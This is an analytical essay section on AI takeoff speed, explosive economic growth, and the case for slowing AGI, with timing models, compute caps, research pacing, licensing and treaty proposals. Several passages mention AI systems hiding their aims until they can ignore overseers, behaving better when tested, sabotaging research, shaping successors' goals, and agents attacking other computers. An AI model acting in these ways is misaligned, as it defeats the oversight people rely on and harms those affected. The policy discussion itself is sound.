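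The gradual takeoff he expected would still be fast by ordinary standards. In 2023 he put the chance of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, at 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he called his view "perhaps less extreme" than that of the researcher Carl Shulman. Dwarkesh Patel described Shulman as expecting something like a thousand years of intellectual progress in a month.

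By November 2026 Christiano's timeline was much shorter. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development doesn't slow. He meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10 percent than 1 percent, and wanted companies to pause some research until their security improved.

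The one-in-three estimate covers both the remaining distance to AGI and the step from AGI to superintelligence, so anyone who accepts it has to consider it quite possible that both together take less than a year. According to thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, two recent developments changed Christiano's mind. AI had become much better at research in mathematics and computer science, and METR had found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. He thinks automation could produce ten years of AI progress in one. In lectures that 80,000 Hours republished as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he says this could lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster.

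Christiano's old and new predictions are hard to reconcile. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19 percent a year, and the world economy has been growing by about 3 percent. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, there would have been no four-year doubling first, and the takeoff would be fast by his test. He was right that AI would start to speed up research before it could do all of it, but wrong to expect so much of the change to show up in economic output beforehand. He says his clearest mistake was to expect slower progress.

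Other informed people give much lower odds. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel there was perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance that within three years software alone would drive an explosion in which something like ten years of progress takes six months. Spread evenly, that is 3 to 7 percent a year, so Christiano's figure for the next year is roughly five to ten times as high. Mother Jones reports that most people who fear an AI takeover expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

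### Why the interval might be long

People who forecast the shortest intervals assume that an AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence from Anthropic doesn't bear on this assumption. METR examined how far AI is automating AI research, but many people with late forecasts think the difficulty lies in collecting data from other fields. Anyone who before November expected AI to stall there has no new reason to think otherwise. Tadepalli finds this obstacle plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm side.

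Kokotajlo replies that current AI's inefficient learning is itself a research problem that will "melt away relatively quickly" once research speeds up. People show that efficient learning is possible, since a lawyer becomes an expert within twenty years. Copies of an AI could also pool what they learn, so ten thousand of them would gather more than 800 years of experience in a month. This would help most in jobs where results come quickly. If it takes five years to find out whether a business strategy worked, ten thousand copies still have to wait five years. Christiano thinks the outcome he fears might not require this experience, because a system trained entirely inside a data centre could already be too capable for people to control.

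Physical experiments are slower still. Suppose developing a drug takes two years of laboratory work and planning, then eight years of trials. An AI that did the first part instantly would save only a fifth of the time. But about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If the AI could pick the successful ones in advance, the same number of trials would yield ten times as many drugs, though each would still take eight years. Superintelligence could therefore make medicine far more productive but still produce no new drug in its first year unless regulators accepted simulations or shorter trials.

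Building factories would cause a similar delay. A new chip plant usually takes several years to build. If robots could eventually duplicate all existing mines, plants and robots in a year, the industrial base would double annually and grow a thousandfold in ten years. That is very fast by historical standards, but far slower than software would improve in an intelligence explosion. A singularity of visible physical change would therefore come years after one inside data centres.

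The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to take even longer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from turning those methods into useful products, and from the changes people and organisations have to make before they benefit. They expect these changes to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A few failures like this give a hospital good reason to adopt new systems slowly, even those said to be more capable.

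They are probably right about hospitals, but hospitals can't stop an AI company from using AI in its own research. Davidson accepts both points. He expects about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it, but about ten years for actual use to go from 20 percent to over 95 percent, because workers will resist and people will be wary of letting machines make important decisions. That forecast assumes that AI does what people want. If it didn't, its effects could grow faster than its abilities, because it might hide its aims until it could ignore the people holding it back.

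### Would the economy explode too?

Economists usually call growth explosive if it is about ten times as fast as today's, or roughly 30 percent a year. In the simplest model, machines can do all work, so output depends only on how much capital there is, and

growth rate = *s* × (*Y* ÷ *K*) − *d*,

where *s* is the share of output that people invest, *Y* ÷ *K* is the output each dollar of capital produces in a year, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out. With *s* at 25 percent, *Y* ÷ *K* at one third and *d* at 5 percent, growth is 3.3 percent, so automation alone changes little. For growth of 30 percent, each dollar of capital has to produce $1.40 a year. A $50,000 machine that did the work of someone paid $70,000 would be good enough, ignoring its running costs. Chips become obsolete much faster than 5 percent a year, so the machine would in practice have to be somewhat better or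 cheaper than that.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the standard objection to explosive growth in 2017, which is that growth depends less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. If AI makes software almost free but can't build houses, people will spend most of their money on houses, and the economy as a whole will grow slowly. This is a good reason to doubt that growth could stay explosive forever, but it leaves room for a decade of explosive growth. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of all work and everybody moves to the remaining 10 percent. Ten times as many people would then be doing the work that limits output, so output could rise up to tenfold. A tenfold rise over ten years is growth of about 26 percent a year. Growth would be slower if most people couldn't do those jobs or if land and energy ran short.

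William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching economic singularity in past data, such as accelerating productivity, and concluded in 2021 that it wasn't near. His tests could hardly detect a technology that didn't exist yet, but the continuing absence of such signs is evidence against the claim that the transformation has begun. Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and found explosive growth plausible if AI can substitute for human labour in general, but thought nobody should be highly confident of it. Erdil's view shows that someone can doubt an explosion in software and still expect one in the economy, with chips, robots and factories growing together over a longer period.

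### Could the explosion come first?

All these intervals are based on the assumption that human-level AI comes before the explosion. It might not, because AI's abilities are uneven. AI research is mostly done on computers, its results are often easy to measure, and AI companies have strong reasons to train their models for it. An AI could therefore become good enough to run that research while still a poor manager or teacher, and the explosion would then start before AGI.

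Davidson's simulations suggest that AI research is fairly likely to be automated before AGI arrives, since it often comes close to full automation while AI still can't do most of the economy's cognitive work. But this result partly reflects his assumption that there is a good chance research is easier to automate than other cognitive work. The strongest reason for doubt is that the last part of AI research to be automated may require general abilities. Researchers have to decide what to measure and notice when a promising result is an error, and METR found that current models are weak at that kind of judgement. If a system needs nearly all the abilities of an AGI to replace the best researchers, AI research will be fully automated at about the same time as AGI arrives.

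The answer also depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means matching people at most cognitive work on average, AI might reach it before it can replace all human researchers, because its strengths would make up for its weaknesses. If AGI requires expert ability in every field, a system would probably reach it only during an intelligence explosion, if there is one. HLMI, which also requires capable robots, would come later still.

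In the reversed order, the public might see little economic change beforehand. A company whose AI is excellent at research but mediocre at office work may prefer to use its chips for more research instead of selling access. In 2023 Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it was adding $3 trillion a year to the economy, though he called that number especially shaky. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion in July 2026. AI adds more to the economy than its developers earn, but if superintelligence arrived in 2027, it would very likely do so before AI was adding $3 trillion a year, as in the scenario to which Davidson gave 15 percent.

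## Would deliberately slowing AGI development improve the outcome?

Slowing AGI down would probably improve the outcome if developers used the extra time to make AI much safer and a more reckless developer didn't take the lead. But if a successful AGI would cure the diseases that kill tens of millions of people a year, delaying it would also mean more deaths from those diseases. How much extra safety would justify the delay depends mainly on whether we count only people alive today or also everyone who might live later.

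### What the extra time could buy

For years, people who feared that AI would kill everyone tried to design a safe superintelligence, but hardly considered asking anyone to slow the development of dangerous AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that this was a mistake. She only tentatively favours slowing AI down, but wants people to approach the idea as ambitiously as they approach technical safety.

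She thinks even a year or two could be valuable. Safety researchers would get more done, and countries that can't cooperate now might be able to later. The public can also change its mind quickly, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020, so a one-year delay might give people time to decide to allow several more.

A delay would also let more people take part in the decision. Grace argues that AI researchers, whose median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similar is 5 percent, have no moral right to endanger everyone else. Governments and voters could use the time to decide whether they accept a risk of that size when the harm would be permanent, and they could end the delay if they changed their minds.

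Slowing AGI development is more urgent if AGI is close. Lifland and colleagues, who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. thezvi has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it that year. If AGI is decades away, safety researchers will have those decades to work even without a deliberate delay.

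Restraint of this kind isn't unusual. Grace lists human cloning, nuclear energy and geoengineering among the valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. In her most striking example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. The ban shows that caution can delay useful work for decades and that the delay can do great harm.

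### If future generations count

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical waste*, gives the classic argument for putting safety before speed. Advanced technology could let an enormous number of people live happily across the reachable universe, so each year of delay wastes a huge amount of potential life. But extinction would waste all of it. Suppose that this future could last a billion years. A year's delay then loses about a billionth of it, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth. That reduction is worth a delay of

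0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years.

The billion years is a guess, but even if it is 100,000 times too high, one percentage point is still worth a century.

Humanity should not necessarily wait until AGI carries no risk, because it could destroy itself in some other way first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against these background dangers. Suppose that they have a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, that AGI would remove them, and that safety work removes a twentieth of the remaining AI risk each year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the AI risk falls to about 2 percent, when another year of safety work would reduce it by only 0.1 percentage points, which is no more than the background risk of waiting that year. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could turn out to be rational.

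### If only people alive today count

Many people care much less about people who may never exist than about people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore asks what would be best for those now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive.

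A simple calculation shows how much safety a year's delay has to buy. Suppose that a successful AGI would soon end most deaths and a failed one would kill everybody. If developers launch it now with a risk *p* of failure, a living person has a chance of 1 − *p* of getting the long life that AGI makes possible. If they wait a year and reduce the risk by *d*, the chance is 0.9925 × (1 − *p* + *d*). Waiting is better if

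*d* > 0.0076 × (1 − *p*).

If the risk of everyone dying is small, the delay has to cut it by about 0.75 percentage points. A cut of 0.38 points is enough when the risk is 50 percent, because people who die waiting would have had only an even chance of being saved. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the risk small in every row but the last. The figures for lifespans and future people are invented.

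| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AGI soon ends most deaths | 0.75 points |
| AGI prevents only half of deaths | 0.38 points |
| Lifespans stay ordinary, so preventing a death adds 10 years, while extinction costs each person 40 | 0.19 points |
| A failed AGI kills half of humanity, and the rest still get the cures | 1.5 points |
| 100 billion future people also count, and will live only if humanity survives | 0.06 points |
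| Only a healthy 20-year-old's interests count | 0.07 points |
| Only the interests of someone with a 10 percent yearly chance of dying count | About 10 points |

Delaying AGI by a year would delay the cures it leads to by a year, even if they take ten years to reach people. That ten-year lag therefore matters much less than whether medicine would have found the cures without AGI. Grace thinks narrower AI systems could help a lot with ageing and disease, which would make waiting for AGI less harmful.

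The last two rows show a conflict of interest. An old or very ill person could reasonably want AGI at a risk that a healthy 20-year-old should refuse. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off favours speed, since they have less to lose and often less time to wait. But people care about their grandchildren and grandparents, so their wishes may differ less than their life expectancies do.

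### How long should people wait?

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that success would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A launch with a risk *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

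The 97 percent figure is a good reason to distrust life expectancy as a guide. Judged by life expectancy alone, a plan that was certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and gave the other three 1,400 years each would count as an improvement. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and his later calculations account for this reluctance.

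The more useful calculation is about timing. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before AGI and *m*₁ the rate after it. The risk of a failed launch starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fraction *g* each year, and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The wait that gives living people the most expected years is

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits, among others:

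| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very slowly, people die during the wait for little gain, while very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

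However, Bostrom's death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, is more than three times the actual rate. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and face the same chance of dying every year, but most people now alive are fairly young and will die much later. For a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months at his rate and 11 years at the actual rate of 0.75 percent. The true figure is somewhat below 11 years, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it is much closer to that than to eight months. So even someone who cares only about living people has a better case for delay than Bostrom's table suggests.

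His other adjustments matter less in this example. Valuing each future year 3 percent less than the one before lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after AGI is also twice as good, the best wait drops to zero. Adding a typical aversion to gambling with one's life raises it to 1.1 years.

*Optimal timing for superintelligence* annoyed many people who want AI to slow down. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read it as mostly favouring a rush and called that position abhorrent. In LessWrong's discussion of the paper, one reader expected people to quote its surgery metaphor in favour of acceleration, although the calculation assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". A reply there, apparently by Bostrom, says that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people, all things considered,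 but that concern for them may be part of a more plausible view. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means that the calculation isn't enough to decide what to do.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied a related trade-off in 2024. In his model, AI makes people richer but carries a constant risk of extinction each year it runs, and a planner decides when to switch it off. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to do so is extremely sensitive to how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

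A simple version of the model shows why. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

growth rate ÷ extinction risk > value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption.

The left side is 10. Suppose that people today value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. This ratio rises as they get richer, because they have more to live for and need money less. If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, the ratio reaches 10 after 40 years. By then, people consume 55 times as much, and the chance that AI has killed everyone is 33 percent. If the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer (*θ* = 2 in the interest-rate formula used earlier), the planner should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4.4 percent.

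The planners agree about the technology and its dangers, and differ only in how much they value becoming richer. Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality. This makes sense because longer lives compensate for a risk of death more directly than higher incomes do. The economic case against delay is therefore much stronger if AGI cures diseases than if it mainly makes goods cheaper.

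Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth could also improve the chance of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk at first, because richer societies spend more on avoiding catastrophes. But this argument holds only if societies become rich enough to pay for safety before they build something that kills them, which is doubtful if superintelligence could arrive within a few years.

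### Would a pause lead to a sudden jump?

The "overhang" objection is that companies could keep buying chips and researchers could keep improving algorithms during a pause on large training runs. When the pause ended, developers could use everything they had accumulated at once.

Its force depends on what the pause covers. If computation kept growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold during a three-year pause, the first run afterwards could use

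3.6³ × 3³ = 1,260 times

as much effective compute as the last run before it. If investors bought no extra chips and algorithms stood still, developers would gain only from cheaper computation. With prices falling by a quarter each year, the same budget would buy 2.4 times as much.

Even in the worst case, the pause delays the more powerful system, so safety researchers get some extra time. But people lose the chance to learn from the systems in between. Grace thinks it plausible that faster progress now would be safer for this reason, but equally plausible that it wouldn't. Raising the limit on training runs gradually would avoid most of the jump in capability, provided that developers respected the limit.

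### Would less careful developers win?

The most common objection is that if careful developers slow down, careless ones will build AGI first. Suppose a careful company would have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one a 15 percent chance. If a pause by the careful company raises its rival's chance of winning from 30 to 70 percent, the total risk rises from 8 to 12 percent. The careful company would have to become much safer during the pause to make up for this.

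Grace replies that the situation may not be an arms race. In her simplest game, each of two players can spend one unit to build a weapon, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything both players have. The table gives one player's expected result, which is zero if nobody builds.

| Chance that building destroys everything | Only this player builds | Both build | Only the rival builds |
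|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 |

On these payoffs, building is better whatever the rival does if the risk is below 45 percent, and never better if the risk is above 90 percent. At 50 percent, each player does better by matching the rival, so both would be content to refrain if they trusted each other.

The numbers are invented, and players may also disagree about the danger. A player who thinks the risk is 10 percent will build even if a rival thinks it is 60 percent and wants to stop. Binder adds that selfish actors should accept larger risks than would be good for humanity, so making AI somewhat safer could even persuade some of them to launch too early. Better evidence about the risk might therefore slow a race more than appeals to restraint would.

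In a more detailed model, Grace finds a case in which one side should put all its effort into safety even though its opponent is racing, because the opponent can use half of that safety work. Making the probable winner safer can be better than having an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. Grace (2023) also points out in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the AI itself may win the race.

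These replies show that racing isn't automatically sensible, but they don't justify a long pause by one company. Bostrom estimates that the leading developers are at most a few months ahead. A leader can spend that time on safety without losing its place, but to keep its place during a longer pause, it would need its rivals to stop too.

### Who would control the delay?

To enforce a worldwide pause, governments would have to find the large collections of chips and be able to shut them down. Bostrom fears that this power could lead to totalitarian rule. A pause that exempted national security could also move AI development into secret military projects, with less public oversight and a greater danger of a coup. These are good reasons to be careful about who runs a pause, but going fast could concentrate power too. If an intelligence explosion turned a company's lead of a few months into an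 enormous advantage, that company or its government might have more power than any inspector enforcing a pause would.

A temporary pause might also become permanent. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they may always prefer to wait a little longer. Grace finds it hard to believe that a halt to AI research would never end. Her strep A example partly supports both views, because the ban did end, but only after about thirty years.

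### What if nobody uses the time?

A delay that doesn't make AI safer only causes more deaths. In Bostrom's model without discounting, the best choice is then to launch immediately, unless catastrophe is so close to certain that AGI should never be launched. He worries that governments would write rules that produce paperwork instead of safety, or that an early pause would look pointless and make people unwilling to accept a later one.

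Grace argues that regulators needn't understand AI to slow it down, since clumsy rules slow things down all the time. She is probably right, but this doesn't show that clumsy rules would make AI safer. Her better argument is that each year of delay gives eight billion people another year to act, and they would have to use only a tiny part of that time well. This is more convincing for politics and public opinion than for technical research, which few people can do and which may require access to the newest models. A pause would therefore be more useful if safety researchers could keep working on advanced systems while companies stopped making them more capable.

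### Before AGI or after it?

If AGI can be delayed for only a limited time, it may be better to save that delay until dangerous AI is close. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5 percent a year before AGI and is 20 percent when AGI first exists. It then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year for the five years after that.

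| When the delay happens | Risk before and after | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months after AGI | 20% to 13.9% | 20 |
| The following year | 13.9% to 10.5% | 3.5 |
| The five years after that | 10.5% to 8.1% | 0.5 |
| An extra year before AGI, if a 1.3-year pause follows | 10.5% to 9.9% | 0.5 |

An extra year before AGI gains little here because the later pause would remove about half of the same risk anyway. For people now alive, a year of delay must gain about 0.7 points to be worthwhile, so they should want the 1.3-year pause after AGI but no other delay. If the starting risk is 50 percent, the extra year before AGI gains 1.3 points and is worthwhile too. If future generations count, all of these delays are worthwhile.

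A pause after AGI also lets developers respond to what they learn. Suppose they think a system is equally likely to have a 5 percent or a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that it fails each independent test with the same probability. After three passes, the chance that it is the safer kind is

0.95³ ÷ (0.95³ + 0.5³) = 87 percent,

while a single failure would have lowered it to 9 percent. They should launch sooner in the first case than in the second, which a date fixed in advance wouldn't allow. The calculation assumes that the system can't recognise a test and behave better during it.

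Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the scenario above, with AGI five years away and a 20 percent risk now, he would have developers hurry to AGI, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. This is the least convincing part of his argument because it uses the exaggerated death rate and an invented windfall, and relies on competing companies to stop just when their systems have become most valuable.

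Waiting until AGI exists to pause might also be too late, since an intelligence explosion could begin before then. In that case, developers would have to pause when they were close to building a Superhuman AI Researcher. Even that pause would need good security, because a thief who copied the system could keep developing it while its original developers paused.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012) proposed an "AI Nanny" in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. It would have mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers, and would prevent a singularity either forever or until people understood how to bring about a good one. According to *Nanny AI*, it would also block any technology that could hinder it and hand over control to another AI at a set time. Goertzel thought building one was probably feasible, though he accepted that it would be dangerous.

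An AI Nanny would restrain reckless rivals, but it would concentrate more power than any human inspectorate. It would also have to be safe before it could give researchers more time to work on safety. The AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making it safe requires solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence safe. Goertzel's plan could still help if a limited system turned out to be much easier to control than an unlimited one. But if its makers got its goals wrong, its power to block rival technologies could stop people from replacing it.

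## How could development be slowed, and what has been tried?

Governments could slow AI development by limiting the computing power that companies train on, restricting the use of AI in AI research, or making companies ask permission before they build more powerful systems. As of early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government was known to have set a limit on how fast AI may advance. AI companies had paused parts of their own work, usually for a few weeks and mostly after their agents had attacked other people's computers. These pauses may have delayed particular models, but nobody has shown that they slowed the field.

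### A cap on computing power

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of computing operations in a training run. Governments would have to impose it, because a company that capped only itself would fall behind its rivals. They could check compliance fairly easily, since the largest runs need a huge number of chips and as much electricity as a large town. Inspectors could count the chips, read the power meters and compare both with the company's records of what it trained.

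However, a cap leaves algorithms alone. Suppose that hardware and spending together make computation grow fivefold a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If AGI is two years away, it needs 15², or 225, times as much effective compute as today's best AI. With computation held at its present level, only algorithms improve, and the same gain takes

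log 225 ÷ log 3 = 4.9 years.

The cap therefore delays AGI by almost three years. This assumes that ability depends only on effective compute, that the cap takes effect at once and that every capable developer obeys it. It also assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate without more computation, though they could improve faster or slower.

| What happens to algorithms | AGI without the cap | AGI with the cap | Delay |
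|---|---|---|---|
| They improve 3-fold a year | 2.0 years | 4.9 years | 2.9 years |
| The cap slows them to 1.5-fold, because researchers can't run bigger experiments | 2.0 years | 13.4 years | 11.4 years |
| Automated research speeds them up to 9-fold, cap or no cap | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | 1.0 year |
| Automated research speeds them up to 27-fold, cap or no cap | 1.1 years | 1.6 years | 0.5 years |

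In the last row, AGI arrives sooner with both the cap and the automation than it would with neither. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* argues that plentiful AI researchers could improve algorithms a lot without many more chips. METR was also confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computation. A cap on training runs would be much more useful before AI takes over research than afterwards.

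A stronger version would limit everything a company does with its chips. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the American government could start with a temporary pause in which companies have to use all their computing power to serve customers. This would stop safety experiments as well as training, so they see it as a stopgap. Afterwards, a company might have to use at least 70 percent of its computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else.

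Auditors inside the company would check the shares. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent, so the auditors wouldn't have to decide whether an experiment was really about safety. A company has little reason to disguise a breakthrough as safety work if its rivals can read that work. The 70 percent looks easier to abuse, since one of the customers could be a friendly firm that uses the AI for AI research.

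### Limits on AI that does AI research

If automated research is causing the acceleration, governments could restrict that research directly. Slowing AI on purpose is now called "pacing". The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, says the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to impose such restrictions.

Dario Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to build better ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84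 days.

Even that is probably too generous, because the old model keeps working during the wait. If research goes *k* times as fast with the new model, a wait of *W* days costs

*W* × (1 − 1 ÷ *k*) days.

If each model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays progress by seven days, and six such waits delay it by six weeks. Six 90-day waits would delay it by nine months. The waits would still give people time to study each model before it helps design the next, which is Amodei's main argument for them.

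Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer wait, perhaps nine months. Companies now train several models in that time, so their research would depend on AI a few generations old. Lifland and colleagues see another advantage in the wait because it delays the point at which an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

To check any of these limits, auditors have to examine how a company uses its own AI and decide which of the millions of requests to a model count as AI research. A safety exemption makes this harder because safety work can also make AI more useful. The training method that made ChatGPT usable, for example, came partly from people working on safety. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy, accepts that the speed limit would need some form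 of verification.

### Licences and thresholds

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed private testers to examine frontier models and have the power to block their release. But a licence that covers only releases would not guard against an intelligence explosion inside a company. Sellitto said that internal models are sometimes a couple of months ahead of those the public knows about and may be the most dangerous. Amodei therefore also wants companies to assess the risks before training a model and before using it internally.

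It is easier to require these assessments than to make them meaningful. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that a legal requirement for a risk report would constrain a company that wanted to game it. Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law, separate from the policy it actually uses. How well licensing works also depends on the body that issues the licenses. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei's plan discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also thought that rules only rich companies can follow would protect those companies from competition.

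Under a conditional pause, a company continues development until its AI reaches a stated level of ability, then stops unless certain safeguards are ready. This is attractive because nobody has to agree on when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2050 could accept the rule and expect it to have no effect for twenty years.

OpenAI proposed thresholds of this kind on 30 November 2026. It wants the first to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. It would locate the thresholds using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*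 (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and will publish its own progress on it.

Perplexity is hard to fake if the test text is new, but it could miss much of what makes current AI dangerous. Most of the gains from reasoning models came from later training and from letting them think for longer, neither of which necessarily improves their prediction of ordinary text. A company could stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became far more capable, so much would depend on the other tests.

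Lifland and colleagues would prefer to limit risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate each company's contribution to existential risk, and the government might, for example, require it to stay below 1 percent a month. Companies would then have a reason to choose a safer algorithm even if it were ten times less efficient. But the limit is less strict than it sounds, since a company at 1 percent every month would run a risk of

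1 − 0.99¹² = 11 percent

in a year. The authors also warn that nobody can estimate such risks objectively, so a hostile or incompetent government could misuse the rule.

### Checking an agreement between countries

All these limits are weak if only one country adopts them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most developed attempt to solve this problem. MIRI expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the size of training runs, while people would keep access to today's safe applications. Because the two countries don't trust each other, much of the agreement is about verification.

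The restriction on research is necessary because better algorithms would steadily weaken a fixed limit on training. But inspectors would find this research much harder to detect than chips, because a small group with an ordinary computer could work on better algorithms in any country, although they would need a large cluster to test many of them.

A rough calculation shows how large a secret project the inspectors would have to catch. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and companies typically get about 40 percent of that in training. In a year, 100,000 of them could perform

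100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ = 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations,

which is more than twice the largest run of 2025 in the earlier example. With cooling, they would use about 140 megawatts. A satellite would probably notice a new building of that kind in the desert, but might not notice one beside an aluminium smelter. Inspectors would have a better chance if they kept track of chips from the factory onwards, because very few factories can make them.

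A secret project is also more dangerous under a stricter agreement. A country that hides 100,000 chips may not be able to overtake others that keep improving slowly, but it could get far ahead if everyone else has stopped.

### How the plans differ

The AI Futures Project published its own international plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. Like *AI 2027*, it is a scenario, but it describes what its authors think should happen instead of what they expect. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan reflects the view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

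| Plan | Who acts | What they limit | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | The size of training runs, and dangerous research | Development can go ahead without catastrophic risk |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The American and Chinese governments | AI progress and robot production | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 |
| *How to pace the US frontier* | The American government | Training, then the use of chips or of AI in research, then risk | An international agreement replaces it, if possible |
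| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | Companies, then democratic governments, then authoritarian ones too | "Unchecked" progress, with no halt to training | Not fixed; an extra year or two would help greatly |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI for a time | The temporary pause ends once federal safety rules exist |

Even with Plan A's delay and limits, its economic model projects that the world economy would grow about 200-fold in the 2030s, or roughly 70 percent a year. MIRI's treaty would stop the AI progress that makes such growth possible. People who mainly fear losing control of superintelligence might accept either plan, but those who fear that society can't absorb rapid change would find Plan A frightening too.

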